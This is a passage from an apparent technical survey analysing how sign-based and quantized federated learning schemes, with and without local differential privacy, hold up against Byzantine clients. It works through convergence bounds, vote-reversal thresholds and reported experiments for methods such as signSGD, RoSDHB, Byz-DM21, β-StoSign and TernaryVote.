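Sign-based schemes also have convergence proofs. Islamov and colleagues list a 2022 proof by Zhu and Ling, which assumes bounded gradients, and a 2025 analysis by Lan and colleagues, which assumes that the clients' objectives are similar. Both assumptions are restrictive, but RobAJoL's theorem also needs bounded gradients. More seriously, Gu and colleagues point out that Zhu and Ling count the privacy loss of only one round.

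The criticism of aggressive compression has better support. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Zhu and Ling's scheme was less accurate than most alternatives even without attackers, and on FEMNIST it did not converge even without noise. Xia and colleagues compared their projection only with a method that sends the largest entries, so it is still unknown whether the projection would beat one-bit messages at the same bandwidth and privacy level.

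## Quantized updates without privacy noise

Many private one-bit schemes build on signSGD with majority vote. This method adds no privacy noise, so its successes and failures come from quantization alone.

### Majority vote when all clients have similar data

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, studied the method for training one network on several machines. Each round has three steps:

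1. Each client computes a gradient on a batch of its data and sends only the sign of each coordinate.
2. The server adds up the signs in each coordinate and sends back the sign of the total.
3. Every client moves each parameter by a small fixed amount in the direction opposite to the vote.

Messages therefore take one bit per parameter in both directions, whereas most compression methods shorten only the upload.

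The vote works if each honest client is more likely to send the right sign than the wrong one. To guarantee this, Bernstein and colleagues assume that all honest gradients are independent estimates of the same true gradient, and that the random error in each coordinate has a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Let S be the size of the true coordinate divided by the standard deviation of the error. The probability of a wrong sign is then at most

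1/2 − S/(2√3)

for S up to 2/√3 ≈ 1.15, and at most 2/(9S²) above that. At S = 0.1 the bound is 47 per cent, so one client is barely better than a coin flip, but a large number of them is reliable. Without symmetry the vote can fail completely. If a gradient coordinate is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, its mean is 4.1, but its sign is negative 90 per cent of the time.

The convergence theorem allows any Byzantine proportion β below one half. After K rounds with batches of K examples, the average gradient, measured by the sum of its absolute coordinates, is at most

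(2/√K) · [σ₁/((1 − 2β)√M) + √(L₁(F₀ − F*))],

where σ₁ is the sum of the error's standard deviations over all coordinates, L₁ measures how quickly the gradient changes, and F₀ − F* is the distance of the initial loss from its minimum. Byzantine clients enlarge only the first term, by a factor of 1.25 at 10 per cent and 5 at 40 per cent. The theorem requires very large batches, since 10,000 rounds need 10,000 examples per client in every round.

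It also covers only what Bernstein and colleagues call a blind multiplicative adversary, a client that computes an honest gradient and multiplies each coordinate by a number chosen before seeing the gradient. This includes sign-flipping, rescaling and random signs. It excludes attacks that use other clients' gradients, such as the zero-gradient attack, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation. It also excludes label flipping and backdoors. Bernstein and colleagues describe their adversary as a model of network faults, not as the most general attacker.

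Blindness makes a great difference when gradients are noisy. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, the error is Gaussian and S = 0.1, so an honest client sends the right sign 54 per cent of the time. A blind sign-flipper reverses its own noisy gradient and therefore still votes correctly 46 per cent of the time. On average, the right sign gets 0.54 × 90 + 0.46 × 10 ≈ 53 votes and wins. If the attackers know the true sign and always vote against it, the right sign gets only about 49 votes and usually loses. In general, if an honest client is right with probability p, informed attackers win on average once

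β > 1 − 1/(2p).

That is 7 per cent at S = 0.1 and 41 per cent at S = 1. The method therefore tolerates up to half the clients being blind attackers, but the share of informed attackers it tolerates depends on how much noise remains after batching.

The main robustness experiment used seven machines to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The network still learned when three machines reversed their signs, although training became slightly unstable until Bernstein and colleagues lowered the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, they compared the vote with MultiKrum set to tolerate two attackers, the most it allows among seven clients. With more attackers, MultiKrum failed completely, while the vote lost accuracy more gradually. These tests used only reversed and random signs, and the machines shared one dataset. Zhu and Ling (2021) report in *BROADCAST* that signSGD fails against several common attacks.

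### Why the vote fails on heterogeneous data

Suppose two clients have a gradient of +1 for a parameter and a third has −3. The average is −1/3, so the parameter should increase. But a majority vote on the signs comes out positive, so the parameter decreases and the average loss rises. No client is Byzantine, and larger batches don't help because all three gradients are already exact.

In *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain this by linking the vote to the median. With an odd number of clients, the majority sign is the sign of the median gradient, so training stops when the median reaches zero, whatever the mean is. In their example, three clients have optimal parameter values of 1, 2 and 10, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and that client's optimal value. The average loss is lowest at 4.33, but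 majority voting settles near 2. At 2, the gradients are 1, 0 and −8, with a median of 0 and a mean of −2.33.

Their convergence bounds for signSGD and for training with the coordinate-wise median both contain the gap between the median and the mean. They also construct problems in which neither method reaches a point with zero gradient. Robust aggregation can therefore fail in the same way without quantization, as it did for the Welsh speakers. However, the coordinate-wise median takes smaller steps when the median gradient is small, while a sign vote moves every parameter by the same amount.

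### Stochastic signs

The vote can take magnitude into account if clients choose their signs at random, with probabilities that depend on their gradients. In *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020) combine the one-bit stochastic rounding described earlier with a majority vote instead of an average. A client whose gradient in a coordinate is g sends +1 with probability (b + g)/(2b), where b is at least as large as any client's gradient magnitude in that coordinate. Jin and colleagues also define a differentially private version.

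With b = 3, each client whose gradient is +1 sends +1 two thirds of the time, and the client with −3 always sends −1. The expected total is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = −1/3, which has the right sign. The vote is wrong only if both clients with gradient +1 send +1, which happens 44 per cent of the time. With ordinary signs, it is always wrong. With 99 clients in the same proportions, the stochastic vote is wrong about 7 per cent of the time.

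The repair is incomplete when there are few clients. If the gradients are 0.45, 0.45 and −1, with b = 1, the expected total is −0.1, so the vote should be negative, but it is positive with probability 0.725² ≈ 53 per cent. Jin and colleagues' convergence bound for general data therefore has an error term that disappears only as the number of clients grows. A larger b also solves the problem, and at b = 10 the vote in this example is wrong slightly less than half the time.

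But a larger b adds variance. A client's vote multiplied by b has the correct expected value g and variance b² − g². For the 99 clients above, the average of these scaled votes has a standard deviation of 0.23 at b = 3 and 0.99 at b = 10, while the true average is −0.33. At b = 10 the majority vote is wrong about 37 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off when clients add symmetric noise to their gradients before taking the sign. If the noise has standard deviation b, the expected median differs from the mean by an amount of order D²/b, where D is the largest difference between clients, but the variance of the median grows as b².

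The added variance also makes attacks easier. Honest clients win by |Σg|/b votes on average, where Σg is the sum of their gradients, and each informed attacker cancels one vote. The 99 honest clients can withstand fewer than 11 attackers at b = 3 and at most three at b = 10. Stochastic signs make the margin vary around its average but don't give an attacker more weight. The break-even point would be the same if clients sent unquantized numbers and the server clipped each to the range from −b to b, because each attacker could then offset at most b of the honest sum.

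The tolerance also falls during training as the honest gradients shrink. Choosing b to guarantee convergence lowers it further. For T rounds and d parameters, Jin and colleagues set b = (Td)^(1/4) in one of their theorems, which is about 200 for 1,000 rounds and a network of 1,663,370 parameters. In the example with 99 clients, a single informed attacker could then reverse the average vote. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. The squared gradient falls only as 1/T^(1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

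The experiments on MNIST used 31 honest clients and up to four attackers, who computed the gradient on the entire training set and voted against it. Each honest client held images of only two or four of the ten digits. The table gives test accuracy.

| Attackers | Ordinary signs, 2 digits | Stochastic signs, 2 digits | Ordinary signs, 4 digits | Stochastic signs, 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
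| 1 | 66.3% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 56.2% | 91.1% | 82.5% | 92.2% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |

Heterogeneous data harms the accuracy of ordinary signs more than any of these attacks. Accuracy is lower with two digits per client and no attackers than with four digits per client and four attackers. With one digit per client, ordinary signs essentially fail even without an attack.

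The table's results for stochastic signs are optimistic because they assume that b is the largest honest gradient in each coordinate, which nobody knows in practice. Jin and colleagues leave open how to choose b. With one fixed b for all coordinates, accuracy rose and then fell as b increased, and it dropped much faster under attack when b was larger.

A variant of the method gives each client a weight based on how often its past signs agreed with the result of the vote. On CIFAR-10, five attackers made the unweighted method diverge but hardly affected the weighted one. The weighting relies on the vote being mostly right early in training. It may also penalize honest clients who disagree with the majority because their data is unusual.

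### How compression error weakens robust rules

Instead of taking a vote, the server can combine compressed messages with a rule such as the geometric median. Many of these methods use an unbiased compressor Q, which returns the original update u on average and has a limited error:

E‖Q(u) − u‖² ≤ ω‖u‖².

Both quantization and sparsification fit this definition. Sparsification sends only some coordinates. The random version, Rand-k, keeps k of the d coordinates, multiplies them by d/k and sets the rest to zero, which gives ω = d/k − 1. Keeping a tenth of the coordinates therefore gives ω = 9.

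One-bit stochastic rounding to −B or B has a squared error of dB² − ‖u‖². If B is the largest coordinate and is three times the typical (root-mean-square) size, then ω = 8, which is about the same error as discarding nine tenths of the coordinates. Sixteen evenly spaced levels over the same range give ω of at most 0.04, so four-bit quantization adds very little error in this case. But if the largest coordinate is 30 times the typical size, ω is 899 with one bit and at most 4 with four bits.

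Zhu and Ling compared training with and without attackers for any unbiased compressor, so their theory covers true quantization. When the server averages honest messages, compression requires a smaller step size but doesn't increase their bound on the final error. If the server instead takes the geometric median to resist attackers, the compression error also affects the final error.

The definition of (f, κ)-robustness shows why. In the earlier example, with 90 honest clients among 100, the honest updates had a squared spread of 0.5 before noise, and the best possible κ, 0.125, allowed an error of 0.25. If those updates have length 1 and each client independently keeps a random tenth of its coordinates, the squared spread rises to about 9.5 and the allowed error to 1.09, which is more than the length of an honest update. In a plain average of the 90 honest messages, most of the compression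 error cancels, leaving only about √(9/90) ≈ 0.32.

Gaussian privacy noise widens the spread in the same way, but compression error is proportional to the length of the compressed vector, so BROADCAST shortens that vector. The client and server keep the same reference vector, the client compresses only the difference between its new gradient and the reference, and both then update the reference. As training converges, the difference shrinks, and so does the compression error. BROADCAST also stores old gradients for individual examples to reduce sampling noise, which takes memory proportional to the size of the dataset. Its convergence proof covers only strongly convex losses.

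### A shared random mask

In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) reduce the spread by having all clients send the same coordinates. In their method, RoSDHB, the server picks k coordinates at random each round, and every client sends those entries of its gradient. The server multiplies the entries by d/k, updates a momentum vector for each client and applies a robust rule to the momentum vectors.

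If all honest clients have the same gradient, they send identical messages, whereas with independent choices their messages would differ greatly. In general, a shared mask multiplies the squared spread of the honest gradients by d/k on average but adds nothing to it. Momentum then removes most of this increase. With momentum coefficient a, the proof limits the long-run squared spread to

(1 − a)(d/k) + a

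times that of the uncompressed gradients. If clients send a tenth of the coordinates, this factor is 1.9 for a = 0.9 and 1.09 for a = 0.99.

The disadvantage is that all honest clients omit the same coordinates, so averaging over more clients doesn't reduce the error from omitting them. This affects the convergence rate. Assume that the average squared distance between an honest gradient and the honest mean g is at most G² + c‖g‖². After T rounds, the expected squared gradient is then at most of the order of

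[(d/k)/T + κG²] / (1 − κc).

Sending a tenth of the coordinates can therefore require ten times as many rounds, which would make the total upload the same as without compression. Gupta and colleagues point out that when c is above zero, compression and attackers amplify each other's effect through the denominator. But the theorem assumes that κc is at most 1/7, so the denominator increases the bound by at most a sixth.

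The term κG² is the error that heterogeneous data causes in robust methods even without compression. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) reduce it in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* by giving every device the whole dataset, which federated learning rules out.

RoSDHB's main competitor in the experiments is Byz-DASHA-PAGE, a 2024 method in which each client chooses its own coordinates. Its bound depends less on the compression ratio when there are many clients and few attackers, but it needs an extra assumption about the loss. Its clients also store four vectors the size of the model instead of two, and must send the server a list of the coordinates they chose.

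The experiments used 10 honest clients, between one and nine attackers and a trimmed mean. When one or three attackers used inner-product manipulation and clients sent at most a tenth of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached more than 92.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with a quarter or more of the coordinates, RoSDHB reached more than 70 per cent and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44 per cent. The gap widened with very uneven data, to 93.7 against 71.9 per cent on MNIST. RoSDHB was also more accurate under the A Little Is Enough attack. Gupta and colleagues did not report tests of other attacks, such as label flipping.

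In the experiments, attackers slowed training more when clients sent fewer coordinates, as the theory suggests. However, the communication saved per round could make up for the additional rounds, which is better than the bound guarantees. The theory and the experiments use very different settings. When clients send a tenth of the coordinates, the theorem requires momentum that averages over at least about 19,000 rounds, but the experiments lasted 250 or 300. The theorem also assumes that clients compute exact gradients on all their data, while the CIFAR-10 test used batches of 128.

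### Double momentum and variance reduction

With small batches, a robust method has to cope with sampling noise as well as compression error. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, tackle both on the client with a method called Byz-DM21:

1. Each client averages its gradients over time with momentum, then applies momentum again to the result.
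2. It subtracts its current estimate from this doubly averaged gradient and sends a compressed version of the difference.
3. Client and server both add the compressed difference to their copies of the estimate.
4. The server applies a robust rule to the estimates of all clients.

The estimate here recovers what compression leaves out, while Byz-Clip21-SGD2M uses a similar one to correct for clipping. Suppose the averaged gradient is (4, 1), the estimate starts at zero, and the client may send only one coordinate per round. It sends the 4 in the first round, which leaves a difference of (0, 1). It sends the 1 in the next round, and the server then has the complete vector. The compressor can therefore be biased, like Top-k, which sends the k largest entries. When the average changes slowly, the second momentum step also roughly halves the variance from sampling.

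A variant, Byz-VR-DM21, reduces this variance further. The client computes the gradient of each new batch on both the current and previous models and uses the difference to bring its older average up to date. This doubles the number of gradient calculations and requires the loss on each example to be smooth.

Byz-DM21 needs on the order of 1/e⁴ rounds to reduce the gradient's length to e, and the variant needs on the order of 1/e³. The compression ratio appears only in lower-order terms, which matter less as e shrinks. With exact gradients, both methods need a number of rounds proportional to d/k for Top-k, as RoSDHB does.

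The result that compression does almost no harm at high accuracy holds only for e² ≥ 64κζ², where ζ² is the largest allowed squared spread of the honest clients' gradients. For κ = 0.125, e must be at least 2.8ζ. With heterogeneous data, the bound may therefore never reach the range in which the compression ratio stops mattering.

In the main experiment on Byz-DM21 and its variant, 20 clients, eight of them Byzantine, trained a logistic regression classifier on unevenly divided data. Each message contained a tenth of the coordinates. Both methods reduced the training loss faster than three earlier methods under all four attacks (sign-flipping, label flipping, inner-product manipulation and A Little Is Enough), and the variant was faster than Byz-DM21. Byz-VR-MARINA, one of the earlier methods, fluctuated strongly under attack. Part of the new methods' advantage may come from the compressor,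 because they and one earlier method used Top-k while the other two used Rand-k.

### Replacing sparsification with quantization

The experiments with these recent methods use only sparsification to reduce communication, and RoSDHB's proof covers only Rand-k with a shared mask. Clients could share the random numbers for stochastic rounding in the same way, so that equal gradients would produce equal messages. However, Gupta and colleagues leave other compressors and the combination with privacy noise to future work.

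The proof for Byz-DM21 is broader, covering any compressor whose average squared error is at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the original vector's squared length. Sending only the signs of the coordinates doesn't meet this condition, because it can turn a tiny vector into a long one. Multiplying the signs by the coordinates' average absolute value does, and the message takes one bit per parameter plus one number for the multiplier. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, the squared error is then 36 per cent of the squared length, compared with 56 per cent for sending only the tenth of the entries that are largest in absolute value. For a network of 1,663,370 parameters, sending those entries with their positions would take about five bits per parameter.

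By these figures, one-bit quantization should do better than the sparsification that Li and colleagues tested, although Top-k would do better on gradients with a few very large coordinates. Sending the additional number also gives up a protection that the majority vote provides, since a Byzantine client can send a vector of any magnitude and the server has to rely entirely on the robust rule.

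## Privacy noise in one-bit and ternary votes

In a majority vote, an honest client that randomizes its votes for privacy casts some for the wrong sign, while a Byzantine client can cast all of its votes that way. The stronger the privacy guarantee, the fewer Byzantine clients are needed to reverse the result.

### The vote threshold

The simplest private vote uses randomized response, a survey technique from 1965. An honest client reports its true sign with probability

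p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

and the opposite sign otherwise. At ε = 1 it reports the truth 73 per cent of the time, and at ε = 0.1 only 52.5 per cent. The two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e^ε, so the report satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

Suppose all honest clients have the same true sign, and a proportion β of all clients is Byzantine and always votes against it. On average, an honest client adds 2p − 1 = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) to the lead of the right sign, and a Byzantine client subtracts 1. The wrong sign wins on average once β/(1 − β) exceeds (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which simplifies to

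β > (1 − e^(−ε))/2.

| ε per parameter | Byzantine proportion that reverses a unanimous vote |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 19.7% |
| 1 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 47.5% |
| No privacy | 50% |

For small ε, the threshold is about ε/2. The formula is the same as for the vote without privacy noise, 1 − 1/(2p), but here p comes from deliberate randomness instead of small batches. The threshold also matches the break-even points of LDP-FL, where the server averages the messages. Averaging the bits, as PRoBit+ does, instead of counting votes therefore doesn't change the threshold by itself.

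The defender does best when honest clients all vote the same way. If they split 60 to 40 on a sign, the threshold at ε = 1 falls to 8.5 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent without privacy.

The threshold describes the average result, but the vote in any single round can go either way by chance. With 100 clients and a small ε, the lead typically varies by about 10 votes from round to round. Adding clients in the same proportions makes the right result more likely below the threshold and the wrong result more likely above it.

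### One privacy budget for many parameters

The ε in the table covers a single parameter, but a client votes on all of them. If a client's whole message must satisfy ε = 1, each vote gets only a small part of that budget. The next table gives the resulting thresholds under simple addition of privacy losses and under advanced composition with δ′ = 0.00001.

| Parameters | Threshold, simple addition | Threshold, advanced composition |
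|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.10% |
| 1,663,370 | 0.00003% | 0.008% |

In the largest network, one Byzantine client outweighs 3.3 million honest clients under simple addition and about 13,000 under advanced composition. If the budget must also cover 100 rounds, the advanced composition figure rises to about 130,000.

With 99 honest clients and one attacker, the honest clients together add less than 0.01 to the average lead, while the attacker subtracts 1. Almost every individual vote is then a coin flip, with or without the attacker. But training relies on small tendencies that add up over many parameters and rounds, and the attacker reverses those tendencies.

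The server could instead assign each client a single parameter to vote on. Each vote would then have the full ε = 1 and a threshold of 31.6 per cent, but getting one vote per parameter would take 1,663,370 clients.

These figures assume that the noise must hide everything about a client's signs. Record-level privacy needs less noise, and much of the robustness found in experiments with private votes depends on this weaker guarantee.

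### Limits for any local protocol

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that the weakness affects every protocol in which clients randomize their own data and each send one message, not just majority voting.

They start with clients that each hold −1 or +1, and a server that wants the average. Any ε-private way of reporting such a value is equivalent to randomized response followed by further processing that doesn't use the value again. An attacker can therefore pick the outcome of the randomized response and apply the same processing, so a cleverer message format doesn't help. In the attack itself, m randomly chosen clients out of n all report +1. The server then cannot reliably distinguish data with an average of zero from unmanipulated data with an average of

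(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · (m/n + √(2 ln 6 / n)).

With a million clients, 10,000 of them Byzantine, and ε = 0.1, this is 0.24. If the same attackers lied about their data but followed the protocol, they could move an average of zero by only about 0.01. The proof requires at least 931 clients, of which at most one eighth are Byzantine.

A robust rule can't remove this error, because the manipulated messages look like honest messages from a different population. The server can only tell the two apart with outside information, such as the labelled examples in Xiang and colleagues' system.

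Cheu and colleagues give a more encouraging bound for gradients of length at most 1. When ε covers the entire gradient, the best protocols limit the error from manipulation to about m/(nε), ignoring logarithmic factors. The Byzantine proportion that destroys all accuracy is then on the order of ε, regardless of the number of parameters. Voting on every parameter is therefore far less robust than the best locally private protocols. Under advanced composition, its threshold falls as 1/√d, and √d is about 1,290 for a network of 1,663,370 parameters.

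These better protocols use public random numbers to reduce each client's report to one bit, so an attacker has only one bit to falsify. Cheu and colleagues describe the same effect for word frequencies. If clients send one randomized bit for each of d words, attackers can cause an error about √d times larger than under the best protocol, although both may be equally accurate without attackers. Even under the best protocols, with n clients and d parameters, the error from privacy alone is on the order of √(d/(ε²n)). At ε = 1, the number of clients must therefore be well above the number of parameters before the estimated gradient is more accurate than a guess of zero.

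Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, separated the effect of privacy from that of short messages. Their clients each hold one of k possible values, and the server estimates how common each value is. The attacker is stronger than in the earlier work, because it sees all the intended messages before it chooses which clients to corrupt. If it controls a proportion β of the clients, the extra error is on the order of

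- β without any restriction,
- β · √k/ε with local privacy,
- β · √(k/2^ℓ) if each client may send only ℓ bits.

With 1,024 possible values, limiting the message to one bit multiplies the attacker's influence by about 23, and local privacy at ε = 1 multiplies it by about 32, ignoring constant factors. Quantization can amplify manipulation even without privacy noise if the server is trying to infer more than the bits directly show. The one-bit limit increases the attacker's influence about as much as privacy does when ε is near 1, but privacy has the larger effect at smaller ε.

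These theorems cover one round of estimation. A server that trains over many rounds can track clients' behaviour, which may help if the same clients attack every round. Cheu and colleagues recommend either enforcing correct randomization, for example by having devices certify the software they run, or using cryptography to get central privacy without a trusted server.

### Four private voting schemes

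Four proposals for private votes use the same majority rule but randomize the votes differently. dp-sign, the private counterpart of Jin and colleagues' stochastic signs (2020), adds Gaussian noise to the gradient and keeps only the signs. *DP-SIGNSGD* (Lyu, 2021) uses the same compressor and adds an optional correction at the server. *Distributed Non-Convex Optimization with One-Bit Compressors on Heterogeneous Data* (Xiang and Su, 2023) proposes β-StoSign, which makes stochastic signs more random. *TernaryVote* (Jin, Gu and colleagues, 2024) also lets clients abstain.

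| Scheme | Privacy guarantee, per round | Byzantine theorem | Attacks in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| dp-sign | (ε, δ) for the whole message | Limits the number of wrong votes on each parameter | Reversed sign of the average gradient, against the non-private version |
| DP-SignSGD | (ε, δ) for the whole message | None | Random signs, reversed sign of the average gradient |
| β-StoSign | ε that grows with d, δ = 0 | Error grows with the number of attackers | Label flipping, inner-product manipulation, A Little Is Enough |
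| TernaryVote | Gaussian privacy parameter that grows with √d | Tolerates fewer attackers than honest clients if attackers use the honest compressor | Sign-flipping, inner-product manipulation, A Little Is Enough |

### Gaussian noise before the sign

In dp-sign, a client whose gradient for some parameter is g sends +1 with probability Φ(g/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the probability that g plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is positive. Adding this noise already makes the gradient (ε, δ)-private, and taking signs afterwards can't weaken that. The guarantee therefore holds, although Xiang and Su call the original argument for it flawed.

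If σ is much larger than g, an honest client adds only about 0.8g/σ to the average lead. Suppose ε = 0.5 per round, δ = 0.00001, and the noise must hide a client's entire gradient, clipped to length C. Then σ is about 19C. In a network with 1,663,370 parameters, a typical coordinate of that gradient is C/1,290, so one attacker's vote can cancel the average lead from about 31,000 honest votes. If the noise only has to hide one of 1,000 records, that number falls to about 31 and the threshold is 3 per cent, provided the records' gradients all agree.

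Like stochastic signs, Gaussian noise lets the vote reflect gradient magnitudes when clients' data differ. For the earlier gradients of 0.45, 0.45 and −1, the expected total is still slightly positive with σ = 1 but correctly negative with σ = 2. Jin and colleagues prove that the vote is more likely to be right than wrong if σ is large enough. The σ required for the proof depends on the gradients and may be larger when their average is closer to zero.

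Their Byzantine theorem applies to any one-bit compressor. For k attackers against M honest clients, it requires the honest clients' average probability of sending the wrong sign to be at most (M − k)/(2M), less some margin for chance. With randomized response, this gives the threshold (1 − e^(−ε))/2. The method as a whole tolerates only the lowest number of attackers tolerated for any parameter. In theory that number can be zero, because the honest gradients for some parameter may cancel exactly, but one wrong vote on such a parameter does little harm.

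Lyu calculates the noise with a more exact formula that also covers ε above 1, and adds error feedback. The server keeps part of the difference between the average vote and the sign it sent out, and adds that part to the next round's votes. Repeated narrow votes on a parameter can thus influence later rounds, even though a single majority sign doesn't show how narrow a vote was.

Without attackers, error feedback improved accuracy at every privacy level tested. On MNIST, with four classes per client, it raised accuracy from 75.5 to 78.7 per cent at ε = 0.05 per round and from 90.6 to 91.5 per cent at ε = 1 per round. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per round, exact accounting for Gaussian noise gives a total ε of about 14 after 100 rounds.

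In the attack experiment, each client held all ten classes, and ε was 1 per round. The attackers knew the average honest gradient and voted against its signs. Accuracy stayed fairly stable even when attackers made up 40 per cent of clients. For the right sign to win against that many attackers, honest clients must report it at least 83 per cent of the time, so each honest gradient coordinate must be about as large as σ. If the noise hides one example in a batch of 256, at most about 5,000 of the network's roughly 51,000 parameters can meet that condition at once. Either training depended mostly on a small share of the parameters, or the noise was weaker than this calculation assumes. The result is also weak evidence about clients with different data, who would agree less often.

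### β-StoSign

The β in β-StoSign is a privacy parameter that has nothing to do with the Byzantine proportion, so it appears here as h. Each client clips every coordinate of its gradient to the range from −B to B and sends +1 with probability

(B + h + g)/(2B + 2h).

With h = 0, this is the stochastic sign from the vote without privacy noise. A client with g = B then always sends +1, so a single −1 proves that its gradient was not B, and no finite ε bounds the privacy loss. With a positive h, a client can send either sign whatever its gradient, and the privacy loss per parameter is at most ln((2B + h)/h).

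Xiang and Su sum this loss over all d parameters. Their private experiments with attackers use h = B, which gives a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 per parameter. For a network of 1,663,370 parameters, the total would be about 1.8 million per round. To get ε = 1 for the whole message by this formula, h would need to be about 3.3 million times B. A client at the clipping limit would then add only about 1/3,300,000 of a vote to the average lead.

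They also prove a bound of 1/h, independent of d, for gradients whose coordinates differ by at most 1 in total. This condition is strict for large networks. A change of length 1 spread equally over all 1,663,370 coordinates adds up to 1,290, so the loss can be 1,290 times higher than the bound.

Their Byzantine theorem is broader than most because attackers can cast any votes and can be different clients in every round. Reputation tracking would work poorly against such attackers. The theorem guarantees progress only on parameters whose average gradient exceeds a minimum size. With τ attackers among M clients and all clients taking part, this minimum includes a term of up to 2(B + h)τ/M. For h = B and 20 attackers among 100 clients, the term is 0.8B. The theorem is cautious, since a direct vote count shows that the right sign wins on average if the honest gradient is above 0.5B. But most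 coordinates of a clipped gradient may well be smaller than either value.

In experiments on MNIST with 20 Byzantine clients, β-StoSign did better than Krum, the geometric median and centred clipping against all three attacks, at both h = 0 and h = B. Xiang and Su let the attackers falsify their gradients but had them run the honest compressor afterwards. At h = B, an attacker who reports the most extreme false gradient then subtracts only half a vote from the average lead. An attacker who reports −g subtracts no more than an honest client with gradient g adds, so 20 attackers cancel 20 honest clients and the other 60 still prevail. An attacker who skipped the compressor could subtract a full vote on every parameter. The comparison also left out momentum, which centred clipping normally uses.

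### TernaryVote

A TernaryVote client clips each example's gradient so that no coordinate exceeds c in size, averages over its batch, and sends one of three values for each parameter. If the average is x, the client sends

- +1 with probability (A + x)/(2B),
- −1 with probability (A − x)/(2B),
- 0 with probability 1 − A/B.

The expected value is x/B. The ratio A/B sets how many entries are nonzero. At A/B = 0.01, a client votes on about one parameter in a hundred, and each vote needs one bit plus the parameter's position.

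Jin and colleagues measure privacy by a single number μ instead of ε and δ. A mechanism has Gaussian privacy μ if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or μ. Losses over several rounds combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a batch of b examples, the ternary compressor approximately has

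μ = 2c√d / √((A − c)Bb² + Bbc − c²).

The guarantee covers single records, and larger batches strengthen it. Jin and colleagues present the factor √d as an improvement on the factor d for β-StoSign. Much of the difference comes from the accounting, because β-StoSign's ε is a sum of worst cases, with δ = 0. Advanced composition also reduces the factor to √d for ordinary one-bit votes.

Abstaining saves bandwidth but doesn't by itself improve the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. If A is much larger than c, both μ and a vote's signal-to-noise ratio depend on the product AB, so a client can send more zeros at the same privacy level without lowering that ratio. But the expected vote x/B shrinks, and an attacker who never abstains becomes more powerful.

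The size of this effect follows from the settings in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. The network has about 536,000 parameters, and Jin and colleagues used c = 0.0003, batches of 128 and μ = 0.5 per round. At A/B = 0.01, the formula gives B ≈ 0.085. An honest client at the clipping limit contributes 0.0035 votes on average, so an attacker who votes the wrong way on every parameter outweighs 284 such clients. The experiment had only 100 honest clients, and 50 of them took part in each round.

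A server can detect this attack by counting nonzero entries. An honest message has about 5,360, rarely varying by more than a few hundred. If attackers match that number and spread their votes evenly, each outweighs about 2.8 honest clients at the clipping limit, and the threshold is 26 per cent. They could do more damage by concentrating their votes on the most important parameters.

Under TernaryVote's published theorem, the method tolerates up to M − 1 attackers against M honest clients, even when the clients' data differ. But Xiang and Su point out that no system can tolerate almost half of its clients being Byzantine if honest clients have different data. The theorem avoids this limit by assuming that attackers put their false gradients through the same compressor as honest clients. An attacker who reports the opposite of the true gradient then cancels only one average honest client.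 Jin and colleagues call such attackers blind, but the attackers know the true gradient and are restricted by having to use the honest compressor.

The experiments give attackers slightly more freedom by letting them set A = c, since they have no reason to protect their own data. This makes their votes less random but leaves the expected vote at x/B, so an attacker who reverses an honest gradient still shifts the vote no more, on average, than an honest client does. TernaryVote with A/B = 0.001 was more accurate against up to 20 attackers than MultiKrum and centred clipping, each combined with Gaussian noise and sparsification. Jin and colleagues caution that medians and trimmed means may fail with such sparse messages because they would usually return zero.

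The value μ = 0.5 applies to a single round. In a run of 200 rounds, a client that takes part in half of them reaches a total μ of 5, equivalent to ε ≈ 33 at δ = 0.00001. Random batches would lower this figure, but Jin and colleagues leave that calculation to future work. They also tried to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the messages at μ = 1. The reconstructions from ternary messages were worse than those from sparsified Gaussian ones, with an average perceptual distance from the originals of 0.446 compared with 0.365.

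### Sign-Flipping as a privacy mechanism

DP-RSA (Zhu and Ling, 2022) builds on *RSA*. In RSA, each client keeps its own model and sends only the signs of the differences between that model and the global one. The server adds up these signs and uses the sum to update the global model. DP-RSA randomizes the signs with one of two mechanisms, Sign-Flipping or Sign-Gaussian.

In DP-RSA, "Sign-Flipping" means a privacy mechanism, not the attack of the same name. Honest clients flip some of their signs at random, as in randomized response, so a result for DP-RSA "with Sign-Flipping" needn't involve any attacker. If honest clients flip each sign with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) and attackers always send the wrong sign, the sum of the signs reverses at the same threshold as a majority vote.

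Jin and colleagues note that the privacy proof for Sign-Flipping covers only one number. A client that sends d signs needs to divide its privacy budget among them, which lowers the threshold. Gu and colleagues object that Zhu and Ling count the privacy loss from only one round. Counting every round would lower the threshold further.

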